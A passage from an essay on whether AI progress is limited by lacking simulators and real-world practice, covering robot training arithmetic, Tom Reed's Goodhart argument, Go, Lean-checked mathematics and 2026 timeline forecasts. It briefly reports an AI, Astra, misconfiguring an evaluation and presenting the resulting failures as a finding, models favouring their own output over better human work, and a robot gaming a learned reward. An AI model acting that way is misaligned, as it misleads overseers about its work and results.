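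That figure assumes that resets take no time. If resetting the scene takes as long as the attempt, the fleet needs 980 days. With one attendant for every ten robots, the fleet needs 250 eight-hour shifts a day. If each robot breaks down once per 1,000 hours, technicians make 20 repairs a day. At one minute per attempt, an automatic judge has to score 1.2 million attempts a day, and with a 2% error rate it mislabels 24,000 of them. The Go figure also leaves out AlphaGo Zero's searches.

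Robots that do paid work while they learn could cover much of this cost. But a customer wants the cup delivered safely, so a working robot has little freedom to try a strange grasp that might work better. Variety also matters, because a thousand robots in different homes would encounter far more of the situations that a general policy has to handle than a thousand robots in identical kitchens.

The calculation may also greatly overstate how much practice a robot needs. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a robot can start with a policy learned from people. At HIL-SERL's upper figure of 2.5 hours per task, 9.8 million hours would be enough to learn 3.9 million tasks. But each HIL-SERL policy learned one task in one setting, and nobody knows how many more hours a robot would need to do such a task better than the best people, or to do it in a kitchen it had never seen.

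## The dispute over what this means for AI forecasts

Forecasters have to guess how much real-world practice AI will need. Some expect the lack of a simulator to hold AI back for decades in most kinds of work, while others think a good enough learner will need so little practice that not having one will hardly matter.

### Data before simulation

The journalist Timothy Lee made an early version of the case for slow progress in his 2023 Understanding AI article *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He argues that computer chess misled people. Chess programs keep improving with more computing power because the rules are simple and both players see the whole board, but inventing a product or running an organisation depends more on knowledge, much of which people gain through slow trial and error. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials for the filament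 of his light bulb. Lee later extended the argument to simulators, writing in Understanding AI that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

Most of the systems in the earlier sections support this. The learned weather models trained on decades of records, and Sony needed recordings of professionals before its simulator could produce professional shots. But the amount of new data varies widely. SuperMimic's world model used none from the real robot, because it copied a physics engine whose equations people had worked out and tested long before. Forecasters therefore can't assume that every new task will need as much new data as the last.

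A rough simulator can also reduce the number of real trials without eliminating them. Suppose Edison had had a program that got every filament's lifetime wrong, but ranked the 1,600 materials well enough that the best was nearly always in its top 100. He could then have tested only those 100.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Lee was criticising, disagreed with him in an interview, saying that a smarter designer could choose structures that work across a range of values, like Lego bricks that click into place, over ones that need every measurement to be exactly right. Roboticists already do something similar with domain randomisation, accepting a firmer grip than most cups need so that nobody has to measure each one. However, the designer has to know roughly what could vary and by how much, and a chemist, for example, can't list in advance all the ways a new drug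 might harm someone.

### Reed's argument, step by step

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) disputes the common belief that once AI can do AI research by itself, AI that is superhuman at everything will soon emerge from inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI that improves itself against tests to become very good at those tests, but not necessarily at everything else.

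He begins by claiming that nobody gets good at most things without practice. As evidence, he notes that AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, and that companies improve them with purpose-built practice environments. Mechanize, which sells such environments, says each one takes one engineer a week and addresses a single failure.

Recent results with games support a weaker version of this claim. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report tests by the research group Epoch AI on Slay the Spire, a video game in which players build a deck of cards as they go. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its attempts at the basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. Astra also won 35% of its attempts at the hardest setting of the sequel, where top human players win about 95%. The sequel came out in 2026, and the models had much less information about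 it. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, but a general model can apparently become fairly competent at something new without much practice. These results don't suggest that it can become superhuman that way.

Reed next claims that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. Most writing about a task is description and advice, and he compares learning from it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is an exception because the code is the work itself. He admits that his claim about the missing data is partly a guess. It seems right for designing military drones or running a company, but less convincing for office work, which leaves behind drafts, corrections and spreadsheets. That material is mostly private, but AI companies can pay for it, and Reed himself thinks its owners have more bargaining power than they realise.

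He then argues that more efficient learning won't help, because efficiency makes no difference when there is no relevant data. That is true while a learner has no such data, but it can usually collect some. In the earlier robot arm example, five real attempts at an untried grip were enough to choose correctly almost every time. An efficient learner still has to make the attempts, but needing five instead of five million would change a forecast considerably.

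Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, partly because a laboratory without access to the real task can't tell whether its AI is getting better at it. He cites SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real software. The people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accepted. This point about measuring progress is the best-supported part of his argument. The robot trained with Robometer's reward failed in the same way, opening the wrong drawer more often while its success rate rose.

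His other reason, which he calls more speculative, concerns markets. Millions of people reveal what they want only when they choose, so the information about whether a product will succeed doesn't exist before the product does. The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Lee also cites. Reed illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan is worthless within minutes.

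The board game is an odd example, since a computer could run its rules exactly and play it millions of times. But it couldn't learn from the rules how Reed's friends bargain. Self-play might produce negotiating habits that no human shares, as it did with giving way in traffic. In the driving experiments, half an hour of human data corrected much of that problem. Markets change faster than driving habits, so an AI would need more data and would have to keep collecting it. But human entrepreneurs can't simulate the market either, so to be superhuman in business, an AI only has to do better than the best of them under the same uncertainty.

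Reed also considers an AI that leaves the data centre knowing little about the world but able to learn extremely fast. He doubts anyone could develop one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. DayDreamer is a small counterexample. Its learning method came from work on games and simulated tasks, yet it taught a real four-legged robot to walk in about an hour. But running a company differs from a video game much more than walking does, so his doubt is still reasonable for the cases he cares about most.

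Reed concludes that AI will become superhuman outside programming mainly as companies put it to work throughout the economy. That doesn't have to be slow, since a company can release software to millions of customers in a day and learn from how they use it. But it has to build robots one at a time. So even if Reed is right about everything else, his argument implies a much longer delay for robots in kitchens than for software in offices.

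### Learning Go from people alone

Some sceptics say that AlphaGo would never have become superhuman if it could have played only against people. We can check this version of the argument with arithmetic.

According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, the original AlphaGo first learned from 30 million positions in 160,000 human games, then played millions of games against itself. If people had to replace the self-play, and 30 million of them know how to play, they could supply 30 million two-hour games in one afternoon.

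Volunteers couldn't usefully play all 4.9 million games at once, because the network has to improve between games. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had 700,000 training steps and produced a new version of the network every 1,000 steps, which makes 700 versions and about 7,000 games per version. With 7,000 volunteers playing at any time, day and night, 700 rounds of two hours would take 58 days. At first the program would need to play beginners or start by imitating human games, since it would learn little from losing every game. Once it could beat everyone, it would learn little more from them, but it would already be superhuman.

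So "never" is wrong, at least for Go, but nobody would do it because it would take 9.8 million hours of people's time.

This calculation covers only the games, but AlphaGo Zero also used the simulator to search ahead before every move. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, which learned without human games or a model for looking ahead. After five months on seven GPUs, it played at about AlphaGo's level. It still practised against itself under the exact rules, so it needed the simulator for practice but not for search.

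MuZero's results don't show that it could learn the rules from a few hundred or a few thousand real games and then play itself inside its own model, as optimists sometimes claim. The published system kept the most recent million games in memory and trained for a million steps, with 2,048 positions in each. It played all its training games under the true rules, never inside the model. A few thousand games might be enough for a system designed for the purpose, because the rules of Go are so short. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too low, the sceptics' claim about Go would still be wrong, since human players could supply a few million games within a day.

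The broader reply is that robots learn slowly because they lack computing power, not contact with the world. This is partly right. WoVR got much more out of a fixed number of attempts by practising in a learned model, and Dactyl and Ace used a great deal of computation to develop skills that worked on real hardware. But computing power can't make up for having no information about an untried action, and a kitchen has no short list of rules to discover.

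David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, accept much of what Reed says about practice but are far more hopeful. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits. They expect future agents to act in the world for months or years and learn from measured results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. It wouldn't need a simulation of the user, because the reward would come from these real measurements. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug trial can't be finished overnight, and that such delays may slow AI's self-improvement.

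The disagreement is about how quickly useful results arrive. A heart-rate reading takes seconds, but it may take decades to learn whether the assistant's advice prevented a heart attack. An agent that learns from heart-rate readings may improve them without improving anyone's health, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

### Exact checking in mathematics

AI has made some of its most impressive progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced new results in three fields, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn around. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and by the next day had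 written it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

Lean is a perfect simulator for formal proofs. The state is the list of statements still to prove, an action is a step of the proof, and Lean returns either the statements that remain or an error. It can also undo a step and try another with almost no computation, as a Go program can.

Peter Twieg, commenting on the forum LessWrong when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that reinforcement learning works in Go because a computer can play games quickly and score them easily. He didn't see how the same approach could solve mathematics problems. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, thought superhuman ability like that seen in Go would be rare but could also appear in fundamental mathematics. Both were looking for fields with fast, exact feedback, and Varoquaux was right that mathematics is one of them.

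The mathematical results also count against Lee's prediction that AI would level off near human ability on many tasks. He reasoned that a student who has mastered physics from 20 textbooks would learn little from another 180. That may be true of a system that learns only from existing text, but one that can also try out arguments and check which ones hold can go beyond that text.

Still, mathematics is weaker evidence about simulators than it first appears, because it differs from cooking in many ways. Mathematicians write down nearly all their work, a failed attempt uses only computation, and nobody has to wait for the result. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap in progress between the two.

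Exact checking also seems to have come late in some of the work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten earlier results from an internal version of Astra. The computation for all ten would have cost about $2,000. People used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and it then wrote the Lean versions. Lean therefore verified the arguments after they were found and did not guide the search step by step, although OpenAI may have used checked proofs in training. If it did, an AI can use what it learned from exact feedback to reason without that feedback, which would be encouraging for fields that lack exact checks.

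A checker also can't show which problems are worth solving. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

### Office work without an exact score

Office work has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task.

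*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A person whose work scored 65% would have to redo it. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as data analysis than on those that called for judgment. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

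*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November that included newer models. Again, none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people.

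None of these tasks involves friction, cloth or a falling cup, so a perfect physics engine would not have helped. This counts against the view that AI's weaknesses come mainly from the lack of a simulated physical world. The results fit Reed's point about evaluation much better, because a model that can't tell good work from bad has trouble improving by practice. But Epoch didn't test whether more practice would have helped. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and many new employees would also do poorly under those conditions. A better test of Reed's view would be to give the models corrections on 20 similar tasks and measure how much they improved on the next one.

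The standard is achievable. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### What the forecasts count

Two forecasts from 2026 seem to contradict each other. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

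The lack of a physical simulator can't explain this difference, because the Institute's question excludes jobs that are mainly physical and its respondents still gave the later dates. They must expect other obstacles, perhaps the ones Epoch's test revealed.

The word "every" probably matters too, because failing in one occupation is enough to delay the milestone. If AI had a 99% chance of passing in each of 100 occupations by some year, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of passing in all of them. "Virtually all tasks" allows exceptions. The Institute's panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results.

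It is also unclear how much physical skill the AI Futures Project's milestone requires. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described systems better than the best humans at "every cognitive task" (quoted by Reed). A forecast about cognitive tasks could come true while robots still struggled to fold towels. The same caution applies to claims that general AI has nearly arrived. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and explicitly excludes the physical world and dealing with other people.

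Friction and wear matter little in a forecast that leaves out physical work, but the lack of a good way to score results and the unpredictable behavior of customers still matter. A forecast that includes physical work has to allow for all of these, and for the time it takes to build the robots.

### If AI research is automated first

The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. If such AI arrives, it could work on the problem of the missing simulator, and may be much faster at it than people.

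AI research suits automated practice better than housework does, because its experiments run on a computer and don't require simulating the physical world. To test an idea, a researcher trains a network and measures how well it predicts data it hasn't seen. Getting a reliable result can take much longer than playing a game of Go, because large training runs take weeks and a change that helps a small network may not help a large one. Astra's mistake in Epoch's test also suggests that interpreting an experiment can be harder than running it.

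How far faster research would speed up robots depends on where the time goes. Suppose a new skill needs R years of research and engineering, followed by D years of real trials. If AI makes the research a times faster and better methods cut the trials by a factor of b, the total is

T = R/a + max(D/b, m)

where m is the shortest time in which the necessary trials can finish. With R = 6 and D = 4, the skill takes ten years today. Research that is ten times faster reduces this to 4.6 years, nearly all of it trials. If the new methods also need only a tenth of the trials, the total falls to one year. But if a single trial has to run for two years, as a test of wear might, the total can't fall below 2.6 years even then.

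Reed in effect expects b to stay small until AI is at work throughout the economy. He points to analysts who attribute most of the recent gains in efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms. The argument for a large b is that people learn from far less data. A person hears and sees about 200 million words by adulthood, according to an estimate from the Dwarkesh Podcast, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of word fragments. The difference is close to a millionfold by the podcast's estimate, but 50,000-fold for a model trained on ten trillion fragments. The comparison also leaves out everything a child learns by touching and looking. Still, a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, so learning can clearly be much more efficient.

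Even a small part of that difference would greatly reduce the time a fleet of robots needs to practice. The thousand robots described earlier would need about 490 days to match the practice in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. If they learned a thousand times more efficiently, they would need only half a day. The wait for results would then limit how fast they learned. People also learn efficiently, but a surgeon still needs years of operations to become one of the best. A thousand robots could together perform 10,000 hours of surgery in ten hours, but they would have to wait months to find out how well the patients had healed.
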